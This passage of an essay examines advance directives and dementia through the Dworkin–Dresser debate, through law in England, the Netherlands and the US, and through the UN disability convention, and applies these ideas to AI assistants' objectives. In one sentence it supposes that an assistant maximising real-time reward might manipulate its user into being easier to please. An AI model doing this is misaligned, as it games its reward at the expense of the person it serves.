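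Dresser's most radical reply is that Margo may not be the person who signed the directive. On some theories, a person survives only while enough of their memory and personality remains. If Margo's illness has destroyed too much of hers, the directive lets one person decide whether another will live. Dworkin believes that a person survives even the most serious dementia, and concedes that he would have to give up many of his arguments if he were wrong.

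The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that directives can still have authority even if the earlier person has ceased to exist, because she has something like a property right over whatever is left, provided it is no longer a person. We let people decide what happens to their corpses on similar grounds. But a conscious woman who enjoys painting is very different from a corpse. The objection from identity also has problems. If Margo is a new person, it is unclear why she should own the first Margo's house. And the objection doesn't apply to people in the earlier stages of dementia, who are plainly the same people they were before.

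### The claim of present welfare

Dresser's remaining reply, which doesn't rely on doubts about foresight or identity, comes from a 1986 article. She argues that a patient's interests depend on her current physical and mental capacities. On this view, a treatment decision can affect only Margo's present and future, and she can no longer care about the indignity that her earlier self feared. This contradicts Dworkin's claim that critical interests outlast our ability to think about them. In *Advance Care Planning*, Dresser also warns that we might discriminate against the later self. If we would treat a contented woman who had always been as impaired as Margo, it seems strange to let Margo die because she once signed a directive.

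*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* defends Dworkin by using his critics' appeal to kindness against them. It argues that it would be cruel to put Margo through a period of life she didn't want, even if she can't remember why she didn't want it.

Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes a less dramatic case that makes the disagreement easier to judge. Mr Amato lives fairly contentedly in a care home and has begun walking around the common areas half undressed. The staff leave him alone because he doesn't seem to mind, but his children know that he used to consider privacy essential to a dignified life. Dresser (1986) calls it "nonsense" to claim that matters such as dignity affect the well-being of many patients with severe impairments. Many families would disagree and would make sure he was covered.

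In *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, Dresser (2004) suggests that families shouldn't be able to refuse oral antibiotics for someone with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities and relationships. But she doesn't conclude that carers should prolong every life or do whatever a patient asks. She considers chemotherapy for someone like Margo a harder case, and thinks it probably isn't in Margo's interest. In her example, the drugs have a 50% chance of adding a year of life and an 80% chance of burdensome side effects. If the side effects would cancel out ten good months, the expected gain is 0.5 × 12, or 6 good months, and the expected loss is 0.8 × 10, or 8, so Margo does better without treatment. If they would cancel out only five, the expected loss falls to 4 and she does better with it.

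This method requires a decision about what counts as a benefit or a burden. If only the patient's own experiences count, the method protects Margo but gives no reason to stop treating a permanently unconscious patient, who feels no burden. Counting what a reasonable person would care about, such as dignity, would justify stopping that patient's treatment. But as Dresser recognises, it might also justify leaving contented patients untreated because healthy people find their lives humiliating. One limit she discusses is requiring evidence that a large share of the public agrees. In several surveys, at least 80% of people said that if they were irreversibly unconscious, they would want doctors to withhold life support at their family's request.

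Dresser has an advance directive herself, with "a lot of question marks" in it. Her doubts did not persuade Daniel Foster, a physician on the Council. He thought it would be a violent assault on an 85-year-old woman's autonomy to keep her alive with dementia because someone now supposes she would want it, after she had said otherwise.

### Patients who still value things

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska rejects a premise in each of Dworkin's arguments. She argues that some patients with dementia can still generate critical interests and that some retain the capacity for autonomy.

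Jaworska's main argument distinguishes having values from being able to act on them. For example, a woman who once prized her independence and didn't want to live with dementia might now be in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease. She no longer cares about independence and is too confused to arrange a visit from her daughter, but she still values her family. Dworkin would say she has lost her authority because she can't run her life by her own values. Jaworska thinks having the values is enough, because someone else can arrange the visit.

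Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. We think our values are correct, we connect them with our self-worth, and we care about realising them whether or not we experience the result. A grandmother who wants her grandchildren to flourish after her death values their flourishing in this sense. Firlik's description doesn't show whether Margo values painting or only enjoys it. In later work, Jaworska lowers the standard to caring, which she describes as a sustained pattern of emotional attention to something. Margo, who returns to her picture every day, might well meet that standard.

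A defender of Dworkin could reply that only values formed by reflecting on one's life as a whole deserve this authority. Franklin-Hall worries instead about the all-or-nothing threshold. He describes Ms Bell, who has advanced dementia and takes great joy in giving away heirlooms she used to want to keep in the family. Suppose that at 85 she still cares about making people happy. On Jaworska's later account, her old wish about the heirlooms then doesn't count. If by 88 she no longer cares about anything, the old wish counts again. It seems odd for the same interest to disappear and return.

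Franklin-Hall proposes looking at each value separately. If a person rejects something she used to value, and can still understand what it was and why she valued it, she has revised that value. If she can no longer understand it, she hasn't revised it, and her last considered judgment keeps some authority. Ms Bell may therefore have one interest in keeping the heirlooms in the family and another in the pleasure of giving them away. The account also explains why Alice, in June, can overrule the instruction she gave in January, since she remembers her diet and knows what it was for. It leaves Margo with two real interests in conflict, and Franklin-Hall doesn't claim that it settles questions of life and death.

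Jaworska compares the two interests in her entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that a period of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, while survival is vital to the present patient. She would therefore usually favour treatment in cases like Margo's. This ranking is plausible for someone who disliked the thought of dementia, but less obviously so for someone who organised her life around avoiding it.

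### Weak links between past and present

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that the special concern each of us has for our own past and future should weaken as our psychological connections to that past or future weaken. On his view, the healthy woman and the patient she becomes may be the same individual, but they should have only slight concern of this kind for each other.

McMahan agrees with Dworkin, even though this sounds like an argument against advance directives. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, reproduces McMahan's example of a woman devoted to creative intellectual work who believes that living with dementia would be worse than ceasing to exist. McMahan would give priority to her earlier life because it was longer, more rational and much more unified. He also thinks that a patient with severe dementia has no strong interest in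 continuing to live.

Ott replies that McMahan should reach the opposite conclusion, because if the two stages are only weakly connected, the earlier woman's authority over the later one should also be weak. McMahan could answer that the earlier woman's claim is still stronger than the patient's. But the argument would then depend on the patient having little to lose, and Margo is a poor example of that because she is among the happiest people Firlik has known.

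David DeGrazia tries to strengthen the connection by appealing to how the earlier person tells the story of her life. He argues that if she regarded the patient as a true stage of that life, she has reason to care more about the patient. Jaworska objects that reasonable concern for your own future shouldn't depend on how you choose to tell the story. A man who expects a painful old age has reason to prepare for it even if he barely identifies with the old man he will become.

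### What Margo would endorse on reflection

Carter proposes judging all these cases by whether the preference is authentic. Adapting an account by the philosopher John Christman, Carter counts a preference as authentic if the person wouldn't deeply reject it on reflection. For example, an alcoholic might give his partner the key to his wine cooler, tell her not to return the key, and then beg for it that evening. She should keep it if he would reject the craving once it had passed.

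Margo can't do the thinking herself, so others must do it for her. Carter asks them to imagine the present Margo as able to reflect but still living with dementia, because the condition is permanent. Her steady happiness suggests she would endorse staying alive and reject the directive.

The directive could still matter if it gave reasons. Suppose Margo refused resuscitation partly to avoid more time with dementia, and partly because the procedure often breaks a frail patient's ribs and seldom works. Her contentment undermines the first reason but not the second, so Carter would follow her refusal. Considering each reason separately has a practical advantage over treating the whole directive as valid or invalid, but it requires people to write their reasons down.

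The imagined reflection is less secure. In *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, Dresser quotes a New Jersey court that asked what a patient would decide if "miraculously lucid for an interval" and aware of her condition. Carter's thought experiment is almost the same, but it relies on the patient's present disposition, while substituted judgment relies on her earlier values, so the two can produce opposite answers. Carter accepts that Margo might start worrying about the shape of her life again if she could reflect, but sets this aside because Margo shows no sign of that worry now. If the illness has taken away her ability to worry about this, the fact that she doesn't is weak evidence that she would reject the concern.

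### The sense of being in charge

*Advance decisions in dementia* argues that patients have some right to autonomy in the present because of the "sense of liberty" it gives them. It also argues that Dworkin's integrity view does not require us to respect precedent autonomy. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin similarly thinks that the ability to control one's experiences through choice deserves protection, even if the choices don't express deep values.

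These arguments give carers a reason to let Margo choose her own paints and her own bedtime, even when they could choose better for her. Dworkin can recommend this only because it makes her happier or avoids upsetting her. A sense of liberty would also add weight to a plea for life, but Margo, as Dworkin describes her, isn't making one. If a doctor quietly withheld her antibiotics, she might die without feeling that anyone had overruled her. Her present welfare explains much better than a sense of liberty why withholding them might be wrong.

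### Whether values survive dementia

How much this dispute matters in practice depends on how dementia affects people's values, and both sides use surprisingly little evidence about that. Carter cites research suggesting that patients who can't make their own decisions commonly keep a stable set of preferences. To support the claim that simple values still let people with Alzheimer's disease act from a sense of self, Franklin-Hall cites conversations with patients that the psychologist Steven Sabat transcribed. Dworkin, however, describes patients whose wishes differ radically from one lucid period to the next. Some patients probably have stable preferences and others don't, and a handful of conversations can't show which group is larger.

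Stable preferences also don't show that earlier values have survived. Margo may paint the same picture every day even if she never painted before she became ill. To find out whether values survive, researchers would have to ask people about them before dementia and again after it begins. They would also need a comparison group, because healthy older people change their treatment preferences too. Relatives can describe what someone used to care about, but their memories may be affected by grief or by years of caregiving.

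Jaworska writes in her encyclopedia entry that the values remaining in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease are typically a reduced version of the original set. If so, the disease mostly removes values and seldom creates new ones. The woman who has stopped caring about independence but still loves her family also loved them when she was competent, so a carer who followed her present values would honour part of what her earlier self cared about. Personality may change separately from values, since a patient can go on loving her family while becoming much more suspicious of them.

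### Dworkin and Dresser as objectives for an assistant

Neither Dworkin nor Dresser wrote about reward functions, so comparing their views with the objectives of Carroll and colleagues is an interpretation that Dworkin and Dresser might reject. Dworkin's argument from beneficence comes closest to privileged reward, with the last competent self as the judge, who needn't be the initial self. Suppose Margo's assistant started learning from her when she was 40 and wanted doctors to prolong her life whatever happened. She changed her mind at 50 and signed the directive at 52, before losing capacity. When she is 55, an assistant maximising the initial self's reward would ask for treatment, while Dworkin would refuse it. If her family had installed the assistant only after she became ill, her initial self would be the happy painter.

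Adding up scores for separate moments may also miss what Dworkin means by critical interests. If Margo scored each of 50 healthy years at 10 and each of three years with dementia at −1, her total would fall only from 500 to 497, yet she might feel that those three years had spoiled her whole life. Dworkin's argument from autonomy, which doesn't involve a total, rules out treatment because she decided against it, even if the assistant calculated that treatment would serve her values better.

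Like real-time reward, Dresser's position gives weight to what the present self experiences, but it doesn't require the assistant to do everything Margo asks. Dresser could favour giving Margo an injection even as she pulls her arm away, if a moment of fear would prevent weeks of pain. A system maximising real-time reward could make the same choice, but it could also increase its reward by making Margo easier to please. Dresser's standard concerns the benefits and burdens to Margo as she is, so lowering her expectations wouldn't count as looking after her. The standard also leaves room for following the directive, especially once Margo can no longer experience anything and so has no present welfare to weigh against it.

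## Advance instructions and authority that outlasts capacity

Many legal systems let a person make decisions that others must follow after she loses capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox legal view gives such a decision priority. If a patient left none, others should use substituted judgment, which means choosing what she would have chosen. If they can't, they should do what is generally good for someone in her position. People can bind their later selves by refusing a treatment in advance, by giving instructions for a psychiatric crisis, or by appointing someone to act for them.

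### Refusing treatment in advance

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets anyone aged 18 or over who has capacity make an advance decision to refuse specified treatments. If a doctor proposes one of those treatments when the person can no longer consent or refuse, the decision has the same force as a refusal made at the time. *Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026) mentions Brenda Grant, whom a hospital fed artificially for 22 months against the terms of her advance decision. The hospital trust paid her family £45,000 to settle their claim.

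A spoken refusal is usually enough, but a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. Nobody can use an advance decision to demand a treatment, although doctors should consider such a request when they judge what is best for the patient.

The person can withdraw the decision while they have the capacity to do so. It has no time limit unless they set one, and setting one can go badly wrong. Ruck Keene describes a man with motor neurone disease who communicated by moving his eyes and wanted doctors to stop life support once he could no longer do that. His refusal was on a form from the internet with a box marked "valid until", and a professional had filled in a date without asking him. When the case reached court in 2012, he seemed unable to communicate a decision and the date was only days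 away. The judge ruled that he had never agreed to a time limit. If the date had applied, his refusal would have lapsed just when he needed it, while he was still conscious and unable to make another.

### Instructions for a psychiatric crisis

In a Ulysses contract, someone who is well asks others to overrule them in a later crisis. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask her doctors to admit her to hospital if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, even if by then she insists she has never felt better. Psychiatric advance directives can include requests like this, as well as refusals of particular drugs.

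The right trigger is hard to choose. When the woman first stops sleeping, she may still have capacity. If her doctors wait until she loses it, her savings may be gone, but if they act earlier, they override a capable person because of an old document. Revocation is just as hard to settle, because a contract she could cancel in the middle of a crisis would be useless to her. Washington State lets people decide, when they write a mental health directive, whether they can revoke it while incapacitated.

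An advance decision in England and Wales can't serve as a binding Ulysses contract, because it can only refuse treatment. Ruck Keene explains that doctors can give some psychiatric treatments under the Mental Health Act 1983 even when the patient has made a valid advance refusal. A refusal of electroconvulsive therapy does bind them, except in some emergencies. Mental Health Law Online's *Advance decision* quotes a 2019 paper in which Gareth Owen and colleagues urged Parliament to put advance decision-making into mental health law. The Mental Health Act 2025 has since provided for "advance choice documents", in which people record their wishes about future psychiatric care while they are well.

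### Why an agent's authority used to end

Suppose Alice authorises her sister to manage her bank account and then has a stroke that permanently destroys her mental capacity. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* (1983) sets out the traditional common-law rule, under which the sister's authority ends automatically, even if neither she nor the bank knows about the stroke. The usual reason given was that an agent can't do anything for a principal that the principal couldn't lawfully do in person.

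Supervision provides another justification. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which describes an agent as acting "subject to the principal's right of control". After her stroke, Alice can't check her sister's spending or dismiss her. If the sister's authority continued, she would have the same power as before with nobody supervising her.

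The rule was harsh on people who dealt with an agent in good faith, and courts made exceptions, particularly for banks. It was also vague about how long an incapacity had to last. An earlier Restatement gave an example in which eight hours of insanity left the agent's authority intact. The 1983 article raises the possibility that eight hours was chosen so that a principal's sleep wouldn't end the agent's authority. The biggest drawback for families was that the authority ended just when they needed it most.

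Durable powers of attorney removed that drawback. Under the Maine Legislature's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority*, the principal's incapacity ends a power of attorney only if the power isn't durable. Alice's sister can therefore keep paying for Alice's care if she holds a durable power. If her power isn't durable, her authority ends, but payments she makes in good faith before learning of the stroke still bind Alice. The New Hampshire General Court's *Termination of Power of Attorney or Agent's Authority* is almost identical. Under both statutes, an agent's authority also doesn't lapse with time unless the document provides otherwise.

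| | Advance refusal in England and Wales | Ulysses contract | Durable power of attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | An adult with capacity | Someone with capacity, usually between episodes of illness | Someone with capacity |
| What triggers it | A doctor proposes the treatment after the person has lost capacity | The warning signs it describes | Signing it, or a later event such as loss of capacity |
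| Who can revoke it, and when | The person, while they have capacity, though later conduct can also invalidate it | It depends on local law, but the aim is to prevent revocation during a crisis | The person, generally while they have capacity |

Even with a durable power of attorney, Alice can't supervise her sister, so a relative, an official or a court has to do it for her.

### When the agent is software

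Legal scholars have begun to apply agency law to AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks such as booking a holiday. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it to analyse what happens when an agent knows more than its principal, has discretion, may be disloyal or delegates its work. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and penalties may not control agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to apply the rules for human agents directly to software. They treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and want developers to build duties of loyalty into how they align AI systems.

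The principal's incapacity has received little attention in this work. Neither article has a section on it, and Desai and Riedl's proposed solutions are meant to help users correct their agents' mistakes, which an incapacitated user can't do.

The old rule would work badly for software. If Alice's assistant lost its authority the moment she had a stroke, her electricity bill might go unpaid. If it kept its authority, it could go on renewing subscriptions and buying groceries for an empty house. Maine's protection for agents who act without "actual knowledge" of an incapacity is also hard to apply. It isn't clear, for example, whether an email from the hospital in Alice's inbox would give the assistant actual knowledge of her stroke. It would be better for Alice to name a person to take over supervising the assistant if she loses capacity.

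### A request for euthanasia in the Netherlands

In 2016, a geriatrician in a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease based on her written request. Since 2002, Dutch law has allowed, but not required, doctors to follow such a request if the patient made it while competent and can no longer express her will. Buijsen documents the case in detail in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*.

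The woman was determined to avoid what had happened to her mother, who had spent years in a nursing home with dementia. Shortly after her diagnosis, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband, while she was "still somewhat competent". In 2015, she revised the statement to ask for euthanasia when she considered the time right, and "at my request". She told her doctor several times that she would want euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home. At home she often said that she wanted to die, always adding "but not now".

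The woman never asked for euthanasia before losing the capacity to decide about it. When she entered the nursing home, her husband asked for it on her behalf. The geriatrician asked her several times whether she wanted to die, and she answered that things weren't that bad yet. The geriatrician later put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman woke during the lethal injection and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician finished.

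A review committee found that the doctor had broken the rules, because the two versions of the request conflicted and she should have stopped when the woman moved. A disciplinary board reprimanded the doctor, and a higher board reduced this to a warning. The criminal court acquitted the doctor of murder. It reasoned that if no one but the woman could choose the moment, her directive would have become useless as soon as she could no longer choose. It also held that the doctor didn't have to ask for the woman's current wishes, because her dementia was so advanced.

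The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the acquittal. It ruled that doctors can interpret a written request in the light of other evidence about what the patient intended, although the request must specifically cover advanced dementia. A patient's later words or behaviour can still rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition isn't the one she described. But as Buijsen explains, once she can no longer form a will on the matter, her words don't automatically withdraw the request. In a separate ruling, the court also overturned the warning. According to Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, the criminal appeal was meant to clarify the law, so it couldn't have affected the doctor.

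Buijsen objects that only a deeply comatose patient is literally incapable of expressing her will, and that the court ignored the state's duty under human rights law to protect vulnerable people. The woman's final request is also hard to read as permission to act without asking her, because she had edited it to give herself more control over the timing. Her remarks to her doctor about nursing homes are better evidence for the court's conclusion.

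Under the ruling, the earlier self has only partial control, because the patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Margo seemed happy, so a Dutch doctor couldn't lawfully have ended her life even if she had requested it in writing. An English advance refusal doesn't require suffering. If Margo had validly refused antibiotics in advance, doctors might have to let her die of pneumonia even if she was happy.

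DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) reports that the review committees relaxed their guidance to doctors in November 2020 because of the ruling. Cases like this one had been rare. Of the 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia that doctors reported from 2012 to 2019, only 14 (1.5%) relied on a written directive.

### Conduct that cancels a refusal in England and Wales

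English law gives more weight to what people do after they lose capacity. An advance decision is invalid if the person has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their "fixed decision". In *Re PW*, Poole (2021) applied this rule to a real case like Dworkin's example of the Jehovah's Witness.

Mrs W was 80 and had Alzheimer's disease and a bleeding stomach tumour. In 2001 she had refused blood transfusions "under any and all circumstances". She could die at any time without one, but might live for another five to ten years if she had one. One afternoon she told a geriatrician that she would accept blood if it would save her life and was free from disease. Half an hour later she refused it, and when he said that she would die, she replied, "In that case, I'll die."

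After a telephone hearing that ended at 3.25 the next morning, Poole ruled that a person's words and actions can invalidate their refusal even after they have lost capacity. He declared the woman's refusal invalid and authorised the transfusion. He gave more weight to her first answer because the geriatrician believed that she had been thinking when she gave it and reciting set phrases when she gave the second. This seems a weak reason, since people often express lifelong religious convictions in set phrases.

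Poole also relied on things Mrs W had done while she presumably had capacity. In 2020, she had given her four children authority over most of her medical care without mentioning blood, though she knew they were hostile to her religion. The case therefore doesn't show that a single remark is enough to invalidate a refusal. Poole warned courts not to strain to find an inconsistency, and Ruck Keene cites an earlier case in which a judge said fleeting statements in favour of treatment wouldn't have invalidated a refusal.

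Ruck Keene notes that the rule could instead cover only what people do before they lose the capacity to withdraw a refusal. That would draw a clear line between the two selves, but doctors might then have to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it. Poole's reading avoids this but makes refusals less certain. People can't restore the certainty by declaring a refusal irrevocable, because English courts treat such a refusal as void. In one case, a judge said he would have rejected an instruction to ignore any behaviour that seemed to contradict the document.

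Judges continue to apply Poole's reading. Kitzinger (2025) observed hearings about a 90-year-old woman with dementia who had signed a document in 2023 refusing to go into hospital for any treatment. In November 2025, a district judge declared the refusal invalid, largely because she had since agreed to go into hospital and left such decisions to her daughter and nurses. The daughter also said that her mother had signed the document mainly to get the nurse who wrote it to leave, and the neighbour who signed as a witness hadn't been there at the time. The ruling doesn't set a precedent, but Kitzinger still worries that her own refusal might fail because of what she does after losing capacity. Her worry is reasonable, because people who come to depend on their carers may agree to almost anything, which makes their agreement poor evidence that they have changed their minds.

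In another 2025 case, Poole advised doctors to ask a patient's family and friends whether anything might have invalidated a refusal, because doctors can't tell this from the document itself. The official code of practice was under review in January 2026, according to Ruck Keene.

### How stable wishes are and how much leeway people want

The stability of people's treatment wishes partly determines how often their later conduct conflicts with a directive. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found 24 studies that measured this stability. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill people than among healthier older adults, and wishes to refuse treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it. This supports giving refusals considerable weight, but even if 70% or 80% of preferences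 stay the same, many people will have directives that no longer match their views. The studies also followed people for much less time than the 20 years between Mrs W's refusal and her illness.

People also differ in how strictly they want others to follow their instructions. In the dialysis study that Dresser described, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 patients how much leeway others should have to override their directives. The table gives the full results.

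| Leeway | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

A rule of strict obedience would therefore have been wrong for 61% of these patients, and a rule of complete discretion wrong for 69%.

### An instruction Alice could give

Alice still has capacity in June, so an English advance decision would not apply. Her January instruction is more like a Ulysses contract, though a mild one because she can always order a burger herself. But its single sentence leaves the assistant to guess what it covers and how she can cancel it. The table shows how she could have written it.

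| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Don't order takeaway burgers, pizza or fried chicken for me. Meals with friends don't count. |
| Trigger | This applies whenever I ask for one of these, whatever mood I seem to be in. |
| Expiry | This ends after six months. Ask me two weeks beforehand whether I want to renew it. |
| Waiting period | If I cancel this, ask me to confirm 24 hours later, and keep to it until I do. |
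| Revocation | Only I can cancel this while I have capacity. I don't have to give a reason, but asking for a burger doesn't count as cancelling. |

The trigger is a request for a particular kind of food because the assistant can recognise such a request much more reliably than temptation. The expiry date limits the damage if Alice forgets about the instruction or her life changes. The assistant should word its questions neutrally and shouldn't use the waiting period to argue with her.

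The right waiting period depends on how long her cravings last. If half of the remaining cravings passed every three hours, one in four would outlast a six-hour wait, but only one in 256 would outlast a 24-hour wait. Waiting a week would protect her from hardly any more cravings and would delay a genuine change of mind by another six days.

If Alice has changed her mind, she cancels the instruction, confirms the next day and can then order what she likes. She has waited one day unnecessarily. If she is only tempted, the craving will probably have passed by the time the assistant asks her to confirm, and the instruction stays in force. The assistant treats her the same way in both cases, so it doesn't need to work out which is true. If she often confirms and then regrets it, she can choose a longer wait next time.

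If she has lost capacity, the waiting period doesn't help. She might ask for a burger every day without remembering the day before, or confirm a cancellation that she doesn't understand. Her confirmation then shouldn't end the instruction, but the assistant shouldn't necessarily keep enforcing it. In January she was worried about temptation, and may never have considered what she would want if she had dementia. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an advance refusal similarly doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person didn't foresee the present circumstances and would have decided differently if they had.

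Alice could avoid this gap by adding a sentence about loss of capacity and naming someone to take over, ideally the person who holds her durable power of attorney. She could also specify how much leeway that person has. If the assistant had good reason to doubt her capacity, it would contact that person instead of deciding for itself. The same person would decide whether to extend the instruction, because it shouldn't lapse automatically while she is unable to renew it, as the man's refusal of life support nearly did. While waiting for an answer, the assistant should probably order the burger, because one unhealthy meal would likely harm Alice less than a refusal she can't understand.

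## Supported decision-making

Under a durable power of attorney, someone else may eventually decide for Alice. Supported decision-making is meant to postpone or avoid this by helping her make and express her own decisions. Another person may do almost all of the preparation, but Alice still makes the choice, whereas in substitute decision-making a guardian, relative or doctor makes it.

The Penn Memory Center places supported decision-making between two more familiar arrangements. People with full capacity decide for themselves, and a surrogate decides for people who lack capacity. Supported decision-making is for people with marginal capacity, who struggle with a decision but can make it with help.

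### How support works

Suppose that Alice is 78, has mild dementia and needs to decide whether to have a cataract operation. Support could work as follows:

1. Alice chooses a supporter. Paul recommends identifying which parts of the decision she needs help with, discussing the role with each possible supporter, and recording what they agree.
2. The supporter gathers information, for example by asking the surgeon what can go wrong and what would happen if Alice waited a year.
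3. The supporter explains it in words Alice can follow, and repeats it if she forgets.
4. Together they compare the options in terms of what she cares about, such as reading or walking to the shops alone.
5. Alice expresses her decision by speaking, writing, pointing to a picture or any other method that works.
6. The surgeon treats the decision as hers and acts on it.

Many families already do some of this. For *A Real Bucket of Worms*, Sinclair, Gersbach and colleagues (2019) interviewed Australians with dementia and their relatives about how they make decisions. In one case, a lawyer doubted that a man could understand an advance directive. The man's mother asked him how he would feel about doctors giving him oxygen or a drip if he was ill in hospital, and he said he didn't want any "messing about". Another man's partner narrows the choice of restaurants to two or three that he can cope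 with. But support can also be overwhelming. One woman said she felt "bombarded" when her husband kept explaining what he meant.

### The right to legal capacity

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries to recognise that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and act on them, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation. It differs from decision-making capacity, which depends on a person's skills at the time. Many legal systems connect the two, so someone who can't understand a contract may lose the power to make one.

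The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors how countries apply the Convention, holds in *General comment No. 1* (2014) that poor decision-making skills never justify denying someone legal capacity. It objects that authorities apply capacity tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests rest on the assumption that the inner workings of the mind can be measured. It wants countries to offer support instead, without requiring a capacity test.

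When nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the Committee requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment about the person's best interests. For example, carers choosing a home for a man who can no longer communicate might pick the one with the most nurses if they considered only his welfare. If they interpreted his will and preferences, they might choose a smaller one by the sea because he had lived on the coast all his life and hated crowds.

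In practice, the two standards can be closer than this. *Freedom isn't free* explains that in England and Wales, someone making a best-interests decision must already consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. But the decision-maker can consider all of these and still choose the home with more nurses.

### Whether all substitute decision-making must end

According to the Committee, countries must abolish substitute decision-making, and adding support while keeping guardianship isn't enough. It originally defined a substitute regime as one that removes a person's legal capacity, allows others to appoint a decision-maker against the person's will, and bases decisions on objective best interests. The Committee's *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) replaced the "and" in this list with "or". Suppose a court appoints a guardian against a woman's will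 but tells the guardian to decide as she would have wanted. Only the corrected definition covers this arrangement. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *CRPD corrections and updates* concludes that the Committee had always intended the broader definition.

Article 12 doesn't say whether substitute decision-making must end. *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a legal commentary, describes this ambiguity as necessary for agreement. Many governments wanted to keep guardianship for exceptional cases, while a coalition of disability organisations wanted to abolish it. During the negotiations, the chair asked whether "100 per cent support" was in fact substitute decision-making. A representative of the coalition answered that a need for 100% support would fall to 99%, then 98%, and so on. People with dementia, however, usually need more support over time. The commentary adds that they seem to have had only a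 limited presence in the negotiations, though they may be the largest group affected in industrialised countries.

Eight countries, including Canada, Australia and Norway, declared when they ratified the Convention that they understood it to allow substitute decision-making or similar restrictions. Ireland later did the same. As of 2018, no country had completely abolished substitute decision-making. But the Committee hasn't changed its position. According to the International Disability Alliance, it criticised Germany in 2023 for keeping some substitute decision-making in a reform, and in 2025 it recommended that North Korea abolish the practice (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

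In an editorial in World Psychiatry (2019), the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum objects that the Committee's reading would prevent doctors from treating someone who refuses to eat because he believes his food is poisoned. He says it would also stop a court from appointing a guardian for an older woman with dementia who can't look after herself but rejects help. He wants countries to amend the Convention and, until they do, to ignore it when it conflicts with common-sense protection. The legal scholar John Dawson, whose work is discussed in the same issue, argues that limiting someone's legal powers isn't always discrimination. The law bars blind people from driving, for example, because they lack an ability that driving requires.

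Defenders of the Convention can reply that protection has often gone much further than that. The Committee notes that people who lost legal capacity have also lost the right to vote, marry and refuse medical treatment. De Sabbata (2020), in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention*, adds that critics tend to overlook the serious shortcomings of the older laws. These are strong reasons to make guardianship rare and narrow, but weaker reasons to abolish it for a man who will starve within days, since he may refuse support as well as food.

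### When settled will and present preference conflict

The Convention requires safeguards that respect a person's "will and preferences" but doesn't define either term. In the same issue of World Psychiatry, the psychiatrist George Szmukler proposes that they mean different things. A preference is liking one option more than another, expressed now. A person's will consists of their deeply held and fairly stable beliefs, values and commitments. The two are usually consistent, but they can conflict during illness.

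A woman with bipolar disorder might spend years saving for her children's education and then, during a manic episode, want to give the money to strangers. Szmukler thinks others may overrule her, but only after all attempts at support have failed, because her present preference contradicts her will. He would say the same if she had never written an advance directive, as long as what she valued was clear from her life and from the people who know her.

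Flynn (2019), in *The rejection of capacity assessments*, replies that an apparent conflict may just be a change of mind. The woman's supporters should use every form of communication they can to find out what she wants, and consult people she trusts. If her wishes are still unclear, they should act on their best interpretation of them. But they can't use a capacity test, or their own view of her deeper will, to disregard a preference she has clearly expressed. Flynn would allow the woman to bind herself in advance with a Ulysses clause and to choose what triggers it, such as admission to hospital.

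Flynn also cites research in which people invented reasons for their decisions only when asked. A capacity test may therefore measure how well a patient can defend a choice rather than how she made it. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to Flynn's alternative, because supporters learn about someone's wishes partly by asking for reasons.

Szmukler's approach seems better for the manic woman, who will probably recover and have to live with the loss. It is less helpful for Margo. When the impairment is irreversible, as in dementia, Szmukler thinks the patient is arguably no longer the person who had the earlier will. He would decide such cases individually, with the people who care about the patient's well-being. This leaves the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser unresolved.

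### How asking changes the answer

Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, argues that accuracy isn't enough to judge an interpretation of someone's wishes, because interpreting people can change what they want. In one of his examples, a man asks his friend what he would like to eat, and the friend isn't sure. The man mentions that they haven't had fish for a long time, and the friend decides that fish would be perfect. The friend probably formed this preference in response to the suggestion, rather than discovering a desire he already had.

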